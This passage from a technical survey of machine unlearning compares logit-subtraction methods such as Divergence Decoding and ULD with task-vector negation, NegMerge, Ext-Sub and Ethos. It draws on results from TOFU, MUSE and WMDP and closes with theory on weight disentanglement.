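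The best way to train the two auxiliary models depends on the data. On MUSE, Merchant and Levy fine-tuned one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the news articles to forget and another on the articles to keep. On TOFU, the set to keep is nine times larger than the set to forget, so models trained separately on the two sets would differ for reasons unrelated to the forgotten authors. Merchant and Levy therefore used an anti-expert trained on all 200 authors and an expert trained on the 180 to keep, so that the two differed mainly in the 20 authors to forget. Both had 1 billion parameters, and the base model was Llama 3.1 8B.

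The table shows the TOFU results. A higher forgetting score means less of the memorized material appears in the model's outputs. The privacy score measures how closely the edited model matches a retrained one in its apparent familiarity with the forgotten texts, so it falls if that familiarity is too high or too low. Utility is relative to the unedited model, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three. For comparison, the table includes two methods that fine-tune the base model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of unwanted answers, and RMU disrupts the model's activations on unwanted text.

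| Model or method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear, α = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank-based, k = 20 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Divergence Decoding, distilled | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
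| RMU | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| δ-unlearning | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The linear version comes very close to the retrained model on all three component scores. The rank-based version has a higher overall score than the retrained model because it reveals much less of the forgotten material. This doesn't make it a better imitation, and its privacy score is lower.

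ULD does far worse here than in its own paper. Researchers often get weak results from rival methods, so this rerun alone isn't enough to judge ULD. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ranks it above four fine-tuning methods on both parts of MUSE. The poor result for δ-unlearning is better supported, since Ji and colleagues also found that δ-unlearning did much more damage than their own method.

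On MUSE, Divergence Decoding has a smaller advantage. It is only slightly better than the strongest competing methods at suppressing answers to questions about the news articles, and it is worse than some of them at preventing verbatim repetition, though verbatim text is easier to catch with simpler tools such as filters. Merchant and Levy also tried replacing both auxiliary models with tables that predict a token from the two before it. The tables add almost no computation and worked surprisingly well on some MUSE tests, mainly where the questions resembled the training text, but they failed almost completely on TOFU. Merchant and Levy suspect that small language models help most when a question requires some understanding of the forgotten content.

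Merchant and Levy also tried small OLMo, Gemma and Qwen models as auxiliaries, whose vocabularies differ from the base model's, and translated their tokens into the base model's by matching the text. They describe the results as close to those with same-family auxiliaries, but the best overall score on TOFU was 0.59, compared with 0.85 for the same-family ones.

A model that gives a safe answer once may still reveal the fact on the tenth attempt. Merchant and Levy tested for this with Leak@K, which samples many answers to the same question and looks for any that contain the forgotten information. The distilled version leaked about as much as a retrained model, and the linear and rank-based versions were competitive. This rules out the simplest form of hiding, in which only the most probable answer changes. However, they did not test fine-tuning, which is a much stronger attack than repeated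 sampling.

### Subtracting too much

The amount subtracted should leave the true answer as likely as it would be in a model retrained without that knowledge. In a hypothetical example, a question asks where a novelist was born, the true answer is Lima, and the retrained model would answer Lima 25% of the time. Subtracting too little would leave the probability of Lima above 25%, and subtracting too much would push it below.

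| | "Lima" | "Quito" | "Oslo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Expert | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Anti-expert | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Combined, α = 1 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Combined, α = 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Combined, α = 3 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.22 |

At α = 1.5, the combined system is close to the retrained model's 0.25. At α = 3, it almost never outputs Lima, and that absence is a clue to the hidden answer. Kaleem found the same kind of clue in experiments on birth cities after unlearning by fine-tuning.

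Merchant and Levy's sweep over α shows this pattern on TOFU with the 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries:

| α | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
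| 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The privacy score peaks near α = 1.5 and then drops sharply, while the forgetting score keeps rising. Someone who measured only forgetting and utility would choose an α of about 3.3, more than twice the value that best matches the retrained model. Utility is still 0.99 at α = 2, so on its own it is a poor indicator of the drop in privacy.

The best strength also varies. With 3-billion-parameter auxiliaries it was 1.2, perhaps because larger auxiliaries reproduce more of the difference that the unwanted data made to the base model. On MUSE's questions it was between 0.8 and 1.0, although the privacy measure was again best at about 1.5. In these experiments, researchers could choose α by comparing the results with a retrained model. An engineer correcting a commercial model has no retrained model and would need another method, such as first practicing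 the removal on invented facts.

Overshooting may do little harm when the goal is to suppress an insult or a passage of copyrighted text. It matters more in Merchant and Levy's example of a bank that wants to test how a model would have invested before the 2008 financial crisis. If a well-informed observer at the time would have put the risk of a recession at 20 percent, an overcorrected model would put it lower and make decisions no one at the time would have made.

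At higher strengths the text breaks down. Huang and colleagues asked their edited model which genre a fictitious author writes in. The correct answer was geology. At α = 0.2 the model gave the correct answer word for word, at 0.5 it paraphrased that answer, at 1 it gave a fluent but wrong answer, mythology, and at higher values it produced gibberish. At α = 5 the overlap with the correct answers fell below 10 percent, compared with 38.9 for the retrained model, but at that strength the model was useless on other topics too. ULD can also make a model state falsehoods rather than show ignorance. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the edited model first said that Newton was never born and, after more training of the assistant, that he was a fictional character.

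### The cost of extra models

A model with N parameters performs roughly 2N arithmetic operations for each token. Two auxiliary models with n parameters each add 4n, so the relative increase is 2n/N. Two 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries therefore add 25 percent to the compute of an 8-billion-parameter model.

By the same estimate, ULD's single assistant adds about 16 percent, and the two 7-billion-parameter models that Huang and colleagues used alongside a 13-billion-parameter model add 108 percent.

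Subtracting logits need not slow answers much. Merchant and Levy ran the auxiliary models on separate chips at the same time as the base model, so the added delay came mainly from exchanging logits. The total delay was below 0.1 percent for most combinations of models and at most about 0.5 percent, though the operator still has to pay for the extra chips.

### Moving the subtraction into the weights

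To avoid running three models, Merchant and Levy distilled the system into a single model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the teacher was the complete linear system, with its three models frozen, and the student was the base model. At each position in the texts to forget, training adjusted the student's weights to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

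On TOFU, distillation kept most of the benefit: the overall score fell from 0.78 to 0.73, still above the 0.67 of the best fine-tuning methods compared. Many combinations of training settings worked on TOFU, but good ones were harder to find on MUSE.

Distillation saves compute only if the model will generate enough text. Merchant and Levy's formula puts the break-even point at (3N/2n + 1) · e · d generated tokens, where N is the model's parameter count, n is the parameter count of each auxiliary model, d is the number of tokens to forget and e is the number of training passes over them. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries, the expression in brackets equals 13, so distilling with ten passes over a million tokens would break even after 130 million generated tokens. A bank running a single historical simulation might never generate that many, while a popular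 chatbot would do so quickly.

Merchant and Levy also measured which layers the distillation would change. It would change the middle layers most, where earlier research located many factual associations, and they conclude that distillation doesn't just alter the final layers. However, they took this measurement before changing any weights, so it doesn't show what knowledge remains after training. Their student also starts from the original model's weights. In the Korean experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues, a student that started this way copied its teacher almost perfectly but still relearned the language quickly, so the distilled model's good scores don't show how it would respond to further fine-tuning.

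### Who can still reach the knowledge

Without distillation, none of these methods changes the base model, so anyone who has its weights still has the knowledge. Merchant and Levy argue that controlling the output is still enough for many purposes, including requests to delete personal data and complaints about copied text, and that editing the weights often does needless harm. Their argument is reasonable for a company that keeps its weights private and mainly wants to control what its service publishes. But controlling the output doesn't help if the weights are public or stolen, and it may not satisfy someone who asked for their data to be erased. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against presenting their own method as permanent deletion.

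ULD and Divergence Decoding also create a risk because they require the operator to keep a small model deliberately trained on the unwanted material. If that material is private or dangerous, the small model needs at least as much protection as the base model. δ-unlearning avoids this problem because its trained copy learns a correction instead.

### Dangerous knowledge

Using subtraction to keep a model from helping with weapons would matter more than using it to make a model forget fictitious authors, but the papers that introduced ULD, δ-unlearning, UCD and Divergence Decoding report no results on WMDP, the benchmark for knowledge close to dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Zhang and colleagues tested ULD on TOFU and MUSE but left it out of their WMDP comparisons.

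The nearest thing to a test is a line in *RA²* (2026) for WHP, short for "Who's Harry Potter", a 2023 method by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, WHP left WMDP accuracy at 53.8 percent and general knowledge, measured by MMLU, at 58.9. Zhang and colleagues give 52.6 and 58.6 for Zephyr without any edit, so WHP seems to have had no effect. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy to 27.0 percent in the same comparison, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, with MMLU at 56.4. (Weight negation took both scores down to chance.)

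This is weak evidence against subtracting logits. The figures before and after WHP come from different papers, although their results for RMU are similar enough to make the comparison plausible. It is also debatable whether WHP belongs in this family, since Merchant and Levy class it as logit steering, but Qiu and colleagues list it among methods that fine-tune the model toward altered output probabilities. We can therefore infer little from its failure about how well Divergence Decoding would work.

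WMDP may be harder for subtraction than TOFU. In Merchant and Levy's TOFU experiment, the anti-expert learned the same facts that the test covered. Li and colleagues withheld the WMDP questions from unlearning because they wanted methods that generalize from limited examples to a whole field. ULD's dependence on paraphrases suggests that an anti-expert can fail even on a fact it has learned when the wording changes. An anti-expert must also have learned an answer to lower its probability, and a model with 1 billion parameters may not learn enough advanced virology to do that.

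Another difficulty is that the expert should lack the dangerous knowledge. TOFU tests knowledge of fictitious authors, so any pretrained model can serve as a starting point. But WMDP's subject matter is part of ordinary pretraining data, as *ICCU* (2026) notes, and a small pretrained model will have seen some of it. Suriyakumar and colleagues skipped the Harry Potter half of MUSE because they lacked a clean small model. As a substitute for a clean expert, they tried a model that had already been unlearned with another method. This worked better than the other method alone when that method was reasonably good, but not when it was poor.

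A good WMDP score also wouldn't show that the right amount had been subtracted. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses 25 percent as a stand-in for a retrained model's score, because retraining isn't feasible, and acknowledges that a retrained model would probably score higher. A model without specialist training can still rule out some wrong answers. Accuracy well below 25 percent would mean that the model recognizes the correct answer and avoids it. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which edits activations, scored 14.2 percent on economics questions it was supposed to forget. They present this as the strongest forgetting in their comparison, but a model that knew no economics would have got about a quarter of the questions right.

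## Subtracting a fine-tuning update from the weights

Subtracting a fine-tuning update from the weights produces a single model without the distillation that Divergence Decoding needs. It still requires training a copy of the model to misbehave, but the edit itself is then one pass over the weights, with no further training. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced this operation and the term "task vector".

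### The procedure

Ilharco and colleagues call the subtraction negation. With τ for the task vector, θ_tuned − θ_base, it reads

θ_new = θ_base − λτ

In practice there are four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on examples of the unwanted behavior.
2. Subtract the base model's weights from the copy's, entry by entry, to get τ.
3. Subtract λτ from the base model for a range of strengths, such as λ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
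4. Test each result on held-out data for the target and for a control, and keep the best one.

Suppose fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.58 and another from −0.20 to −0.30. The task vector then has the entries 0.08 and −0.10. At λ = 0.5, the edited weights are 0.46 and −0.15.

Adding the update τ to the base model's weights at full strength gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting τ moves the weights from the base model in the opposite direction. Researchers hope that if adding τ makes a model more toxic, subtracting it will make the model less toxic. The arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee this, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights.

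The standard form works only between models that share an architecture and pretrained starting weights. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) added task vectors to image models that had the same architecture but different pretraining. Accuracy on the corresponding tasks stayed at about 56 percent, although the additions were meant to raise it.

### Image classifiers

Ilharco and colleagues first tried negation on CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match pictures with text and so can classify pictures given only the names of the categories. The eight target tasks included recognizing handwritten digits, traffic signs, car models and types of land in satellite pictures. The control task was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects. The table shows accuracy in percent for ViT-L/14, the largest of the three versions they edited, averaged across the eight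 targets and given separately for the control.

| | Targets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Negation | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The small loss on ImageNet is partly a result of how the researchers chose λ. They tried 21 values from 0 to 1 and took the highest that preserved at least 95 percent of the original ImageNet accuracy. Because this rule limits the ImageNet loss in advance, the main finding is how much accuracy on the target tasks fell within that limit.

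Each layer of the random vector had the same length as the corresponding layer of the task vector, but a random direction. It lowered ImageNet accuracy as much as negation did, but it lowered accuracy on the target tasks by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for negation. The effect of negation therefore depends on the direction of the task vector, not only on its size.

Accuracy on some of the targets fell too far to count as forgetting. On handwritten digits, it went from 76.4 to 2.7 percent. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10 percent, so the edited model must still contain some information about the right answers, as with WMDP scores well below 25 percent. The selection rule makes such overshooting more likely because it picks the highest strength that keeps accuracy on the control acceptable, without comparing accuracy on the target with that of a model that never learned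 the task.

Negation had the least effect on recognizing scenes such as churches and towers, where accuracy only fell from 68.3 to 50.8 percent. Scenes were also the target on which fine-tuning had helped least, and across the targets, the more accuracy fine-tuning added, the more negation took away. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that a small gain leaves the task vector with a less clear direction, and they acknowledge as a limitation that negation is weakest where the model already shows the behavior strongly. They also suspected that the weak effect on scenes came from their overlap with ImageNet, but removing the overlapping categories from the control changed little.

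### Toxic text

For language, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity rating above 0.8. They generated 1,000 texts from each model and counted those that the classifier Detoxify marked as toxic. As a control, they measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and chose the largest λ that raised perplexity by no more than 0.5.

| | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
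|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Negation | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Negation reduced the number of toxic texts from 48 to 8, which is too large a drop to be chance. Fine-tuning on harmless comments left 18 toxic texts. Negation's advantage over this method is less certain, because two samples of this size could occasionally differ by ten texts by chance. Negation also changed perplexity less than fine-tuning did.

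The method worked less well on smaller models. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.3 to 1.8 percent on GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7 to 2.5 percent on GPT-2 Small. On GPT-2 Small, the random vector lowered the share to 3.2 percent, so it's hard to say whether negation had any effect.

All 1,000 texts started with the same words, "I don't care if this is controversial", so this is a narrow test of suppression. The researchers also used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and on GPT-2 Large toxicity again fell with perplexity nearly unchanged. They note that much toxicity remained on the challenging prompts. These perplexities can't be compared with those for DExperts, because they measure how well the edited model predicts human writing, while the DExperts perplexities measure how fluent the model's own output was.

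### The comparison with gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses fine-tuning by training the model to make the unwanted text less probable. It has no natural stopping point, a problem that Ji and colleagues criticized. After gradient ascent, GPT-2 Large produced no toxic texts because it no longer produced any meaningful text.

This comparison is unfair to gradient ascent, because Ilharco and colleagues tuned the strength of negation to protect performance on the control task but applied gradient ascent in full. In an appendix, they made the comparison fairer for the image models by moving the weights only part of the way from the base model to the one damaged by gradient ascent. This gave a better trade-off between target and control performance than negation did. They recommend this variant for models that already show the unwanted behavior strongly.

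The 2022 experiments establish that a small change to the weights in a well-chosen direction can suppress a behavior with little loss of performance on one control, but not that the opposite of a fine-tuning update is the best direction.

### Agreement across several fine-tunes

A task vector depends on the fine-tuning procedure as well as the data. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2024) varied settings such as the learning rate and found that accuracy on the target task after negation differed by up to 15 percentage points. The usual remedy is to fine-tune many copies, test each at about 20 negation strengths and keep only the best.

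NegMerge uses all the fine-tuned copies. It checks whether every fine-tune moved a given weight in the same direction. If three runs change a weight by 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02, NegMerge takes the average, 0.02. If they change it by 0.03, −0.01 and 0.01, it leaves that weight unchanged. With 30 runs, only about one weight in ten moves in the same direction every time. The search for λ takes 20 evaluations instead of 600, because there is only one merged vector to test.

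On CLIP ViT-L/14, NegMerge lowered average accuracy on the eight targets to 17.3 percent, compared with 19.2 for the best single fine-tune, with ImageNet at 72.1 in both cases. Averaging all the vectors without checking their signs already reached 18.1, so more than half of this modest gain came from averaging. The signs do carry information, though. When Kim and colleagues tried to make a smaller CLIP model forget car models, accuracy fell to 27.4 percent using only the weights on which the runs agreed, 31.7 using all of them and 40.2 using only those on which they disagreed, at nearly the same cost to ImageNet. (Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network helped far more than merging. On this smaller model it brought the eight-target average from 23.6 down to 8.9 percent.)

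Kim and colleagues also compared negation with retraining, which few studies of the method do. They tried to make a small image classifier forget a random tenth of its training pictures. A model retrained without those pictures still classified 94.8 percent of them correctly, because it had learned from similar ones. Plain negation scored 94.9 percent on them but lost nearly three points on new pictures. NegMerge scored 96.6 percent, so it forgot slightly too little, and it lost about one and a half points on new pictures. Across four measures, NegMerge differed from the retrained model by an average of 1.1 points, and plain negation by 1.6.

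NegMerge removes from the update whatever varies between fine-tuning runs, but it can't remove what every run learns along with the target, such as the general look of the pictures. Its experiments were all on images, and this limitation is more serious in text.

### Separating the unwanted part from general skill

A model that writes convincing lies or insults has also learned to write well, stay on topic and follow instructions, so subtracting its whole task vector removes some of those skills too. Subtracting an anti-expert's logits causes the same problem, which DExperts solves by adding an expert's logits. Two methods apply a similar fix to weights.

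In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained LoRA adapters for LLaMA-7B. An expert adapter learned to follow ordinary instructions, and an anti-expert learned to give toxic or untruthful answers. Direct subtraction gives expert − λ · anti-expert. Their alternative, Extraction-before-Subtraction (Ext-Sub), treats each row of an adapter's matrix as a vector. The direction halfway between the expert's vector and the anti-expert's stands for the general skill they share. Ext-Sub leaves out the part of the anti-expert's vector that lies along this direction and subtracts the rest.

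Suppose an expert row is (1, 0) and an anti-expert row is (0.6, 0.8). The shared part of the anti-expert's row is (0.8, 0.4), and the unwanted part is the remainder, (−0.2, 0.4). At λ = 1, direct subtraction gives (0.4, −0.8), which reduces the expert's own component from 1 to 0.4, while Ext-Sub gives (1.2, −0.4), which increases it to 1.2.

That growth is no accident of the example. If u⁺ and u⁻ are arrows of length 1 in the directions of the expert's and anti-expert's rows, and the anti-expert's row has length n, the formula for the new row simplifies to

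new row = expert row + (λn/2) · (u⁺ − u⁻)

At λ = 1, Ext-Sub therefore subtracts half of the anti-expert and adds a vector of the same length in the expert's direction. This is very close to the DExperts formula, with rows of weights in place of logits. So some of the benefit could come from strengthening the expert, and the main comparisons don't include a model with only that change.

The researchers tested toxicity with 200 instructions, half of them toxic, and show each method at its best strength:

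| | Toxic responses, first expert | Toxic responses, second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| Direct subtraction | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| Ext-Sub | 6.0% | 10.5% |

The two experts were trained on different sets of instructions. Direct subtraction had no clear effect on either, since the difference between 12.5 and 10.0 percent of 200 responses is only five responses (25 and 20). Ext-Sub roughly halved the first expert's toxic responses, from 25 to 12, but these numbers are also small. It improved truthfulness less. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the first expert chose the true answer 33.3 percent of the time before subtraction, 33.5 percent after direct subtraction and 36.0 percent after Ext-Sub.

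The clearest difference between the methods is how much can be subtracted before the model's text degrades. From about λ = 0.6, direct subtraction made the model repeat itself. Asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster, it chose the tortoise and then kept restating its reasons. At λ = 1 the text was unreadable. With Ext-Sub, the model still produced normal text at λ = 2, which subtracts as much of the anti-expert as direct subtraction does at λ = 1. Hu and colleagues found no large change in general abilities with either method, but for direct subtraction they tested those abilities only at λ = 0.2.

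*Ethos* (Gao, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes another method with the same goal. The method first fine-tunes the model on harmless comments, so that the model learns what online comments look like. It then uses singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix into independent components, and calculates how much the toxic task vector changes each one. The method treats small changes as general knowledge and discards them, subtracting only the large ones.

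The results for OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, make it possible to tell the two ideas apart:

| | Toxic responses | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.5% | 12.5 |
| Negation | 1.0% | 16.6 |
| Negation with the filter | 1.5% | 16.6 |
| Negation after fine-tuning on harmless comments | 1.0% | 12.7 |
| Ethos (both) | 0.0% | 12.6 |

Fine-tuning on harmless comments accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It prevents the 33 percent rise in perplexity, while the filter alone prevents none of it. Adding the filter to the fine-tuning improves the results very little, even if, as Gao and colleagues explain, the filter needs the fine-tuning to line up the components properly. An engineer could skip the decomposition and get most of the benefit from a second, harmless dataset.

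Plain negation looks worse in this table than it did in 2022, when perplexity rose by only 3 percent, mostly because the strength, λ, was chosen differently. Gao and colleagues applied the same λ to every method and found that perplexity surges under negation when λ exceeds 0.5. The 2022 rule allowed perplexity to rise by at most half a point, so it would have excluded the λ used here, which gave a perplexity of 16.6.

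Separating the two parts mattered less for social bias. Gao and colleagues measured how often GPT-2 preferred a stereotyped sentence about gender to an anti-stereotyped one, where 50 percent would mean no preference. Negation lowered this from 68.7 to 62.7 percent and Ethos lowered it to 62.6, though Ethos damaged the model's ability to recognize meaningful sentences slightly less. In *Bias Vector*, Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi also apply plain negation to social bias. They train a model on biased text and subtract the resulting change in weights, so they don't have to write debiasing examples by hand.

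### Memorized text and knowledge

Negation has had mixed results at removing knowledge. One favorable result comes from Gao and colleagues, who tested whether GPT-Neo, an open model, would complete passages from its training data word for word. They fine-tuned it further on those passages and subtracted the task vector. For the version with 1.3 billion parameters, exact completions fell from 44.7 to 3.8 percent, while perplexity rose only from 11.3 to 11.8. That is near the 1.9 percent completed by a GPT-2 model of similar size that had never trained on this dataset. The GPT-2 model is a fair stand-in for a model that doesn't know the passages, although it isn't GPT-Neo retrained without them. Ethos did no better than plain negation in this test, which had no harmless dataset to learn from first.

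On the MUSE benchmark, negation had almost no effect. Lee, Huang and colleagues (*MUSE*, 2024) fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on news articles and another on the Harry Potter books. They then trained each for ten more epochs on the text it was meant to forget and subtracted the resulting weight change at λ = 1. The table gives the overlap with the correct text or answers. "Kept" refers to questions about material the model should still know.

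| | News: verbatim | News: questions | News: kept | Books: verbatim | Books: questions | Books: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Weight negation | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| WHP | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

Negating task vectors preserved utility because it barely changed the model. The benchmark's table contradicts both claims in its introduction, that task vectors are "especially effective" at removing memorized content and that they sharply reduce utility.

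Lee and colleagues' version of the "Who's Harry Potter" method (WHP) uses the same two models as weight negation but subtracts their output probabilities instead of their weights. It cut verbatim repetition to near the retrained model's level on both datasets, though on the news articles it also halved what the model should have kept. The further-trained model must therefore have differed from the original, at least in its outputs, in a way that subtraction could use.

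Negation may have failed because the model had too little left to learn. It could already recite the Harry Potter passages almost perfectly, so ten more epochs on them would hardly have changed its weights, and subtracting such a small vector changes little. Ilharco and colleagues had described this limitation. GPT-Neo recited fewer than half of its passages, which left it more to learn. The explanation fits the news articles less well, because the model's overlap with them was only 58 percent before the edit. Another possible cause is that Lee and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout, while a small vector may need a larger multiple.

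*Revisiting the Past* (2025) avoids the first problem by going back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the material to forget, and fine-tuning that copy on the material. The copy hasn't learned the material yet, so the task vector should be large and have a clear direction. A second vector, from an equal amount of material to keep, counterbalances the first. The approach suits a developer who has saved earlier versions of a model, but outsiders who download only the finished weights can't use it.

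*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for negation on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. When the task is to forget 1 percent of the data, plain negation achieves higher forget quality than most methods that train the model to forget, but it reduces utility, which most of those methods maintain. The paper proposes scaling the subtraction separately for each weight, according to how much that weight seems to matter for what the model should forget and what it should keep. This improved both scores over plain negation on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. However, *Revisiting the Past* leaves forget quality out of its main results because the measure is so sensitive and often gives values too low to compare.

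There is little evidence on removing dangerous knowledge this way beyond the result in *RA²*, where weight negation reduced Zephyr to chance on both WMDP and MMLU. A model that has lost its general knowledge will also fail questions about virology, so this result doesn't show that negation removes dangerous knowledge selectively. A weaker negation might have done better.

### Negation between different models

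Park and Cho avoid needing shared starting weights by describing how fine-tuning changes a model's judgments, which they can compare even between models with unrelated weights.

One method uses CLIP-type models, which score how well a picture matches a phrase. For a set of unlabeled pictures and a list of category names, it records how much fine-tuning raised or lowered each score. The resulting table has one row per picture and one column per name, so its shape doesn't depend on the model that produced it. To make a second model forget the task, the method calculates the linear change to that model's picture representations that would best reproduce the negative of this table, then multiplies the change into the model's last layer. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it requires no training.

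This works because different models learn the same task in somewhat similar ways. Tables for the same task from different models had an average similarity of 0.47, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.23 for different tasks on the same model.

Park and Cho tried 240 combinations of source model, task and edited model across six model families. Their two controls were ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. The table gives accuracy in percent at λ = 1.

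| | Target | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, from another model | 61.0 → 25.8 | 75.8 → 71.3 | 72.3 → 65.7 |
| New method, from the same model | 58.3 → 22.1 | 77.0 → 74.3 | 71.5 → 67.3 |
| Weight negation, same model | 58.3 → 28.2 | 77.0 → 63.5 | 71.5 → 70.0 |

Subtracting a fine-tuning update taken from another model lowered accuracy on the target task by 35.2 points, but also lowered it by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet. At half the strength, target accuracy still fell by 23.0 points, while CIFAR-100 and ImageNet fell by only 1.0 and 1.7. At strengths above λ = 1, the edit was no longer selective, and accuracy fell on the target and control tasks alike.

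The last row matters for interpreting the 2022 experiments, in which Ilharco and colleagues used ImageNet as their only control for image models. Weight negation lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1.6 points, which would have easily passed the 95 percent rule, but it lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 13.4 points. An edit can look selective on one control and do considerable damage on another, and tuning λ on a single control would miss that damage.

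The new method's main version changes only the last layer, so the earlier layers process the task as they did before. Anyone who knows the change could usually undo it by applying the inverse. The method therefore suppresses the task, much like subtraction on the logits. Park and Cho also tested a version that trains a LoRA adapter throughout the part of the model that processes images. It removed less of the target, 26.0 points, and lowered scores by 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on ImageNet. Neither version applies to ordinary language models, because both depend on matching phrases with images or, in a smaller experiment, with sounds.

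### Model sizes

Published tests of weight subtraction on language models range from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B. In the 2022 experiments, the method worked better on larger models. Subtraction reduced the number of toxic texts by about a third on GPT-2 Small, more than half on Medium, and five sixths on Large, which has 774 million parameters.

This trend may not continue. On 7-billion-parameter models that follow instructions, direct subtraction had almost no effect on toxicity in Hu and colleagues' tests. The refined methods did better but only about halved toxicity. Ext-Sub reduced it from 12.5 to 6.0 percent, and Ethos from 10.5 to 5.0 percent. These models were trained differently from GPT-2 and tested on different prompts, including 100 instructions chosen to provoke toxic answers, so size may not explain the weaker results.

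## When subtraction is exact and when it is not

A model's size doesn't reliably predict whether subtraction will work on it, but theory gives some conditions, which differ for weights and logits. A network's outputs depend nonlinearly on its weights, so subtracting weights has exact effects only in special cases. Subtracting logits is linear by construction, so its errors come from something other than nonlinearity.

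### Three premises

The argument for subtracting a task vector from the weights goes as follows:

1. The behavior has its own direction. Fine-tuning on the unwanted examples moved the weights in a way that produces the behavior and nothing else.
2. The model responds linearly along this direction. If adding the vector raises a logit by 1, subtracting it lowers the logit by 1.
3. Other behaviors don't depend on this direction, so the controls stay the same however far the weights move along it.

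If all of this is true, an engineer can weaken the target as much as necessary without harming anything else. To match a retrained model, the engineer would still have to find the right λ.

In the experiments on toxic comments, the fine-tuned models learned the commenting style as well as the toxicity, which is evidence against toxicity having a direction of its own.

Linearity can fail even in a model with a single weight. Suppose a logit equals w², and w is 0 in the base model. Fine-tuning moves w to 1, which raises the logit from 0 to 1. Subtracting the task vector from the base weight moves w to −1, which also raises the logit to 1, so negation strengthens the behavior as much as fine-tuning did.

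### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave the requirement about other behaviors an exact form, which they call weight disentanglement. Each task vector may change the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x. If someone subtracts several task vectors τₛ at strengths λₛ, the model is disentangled when

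f(x; θ_base − Σₛ λₛτₛ) = f(x; θ_base − λₜτₜ) for every input x from task t

f(x; θ_base − Σₛ λₛτₛ) = f(x; θ_base) for every input x from none of the tasks

A negative λ means adding a vector. With only one vector, the first line is trivially true, and the second line requires the model to answer everything outside the task exactly as before.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic needs no condition other than weight disentanglement. But disentanglement only protects the controls and doesn't determine what happens to the target behavior. If w affected nothing else, the model with the logit w² could be perfectly disentangled, and negation would still make the behavior worse.

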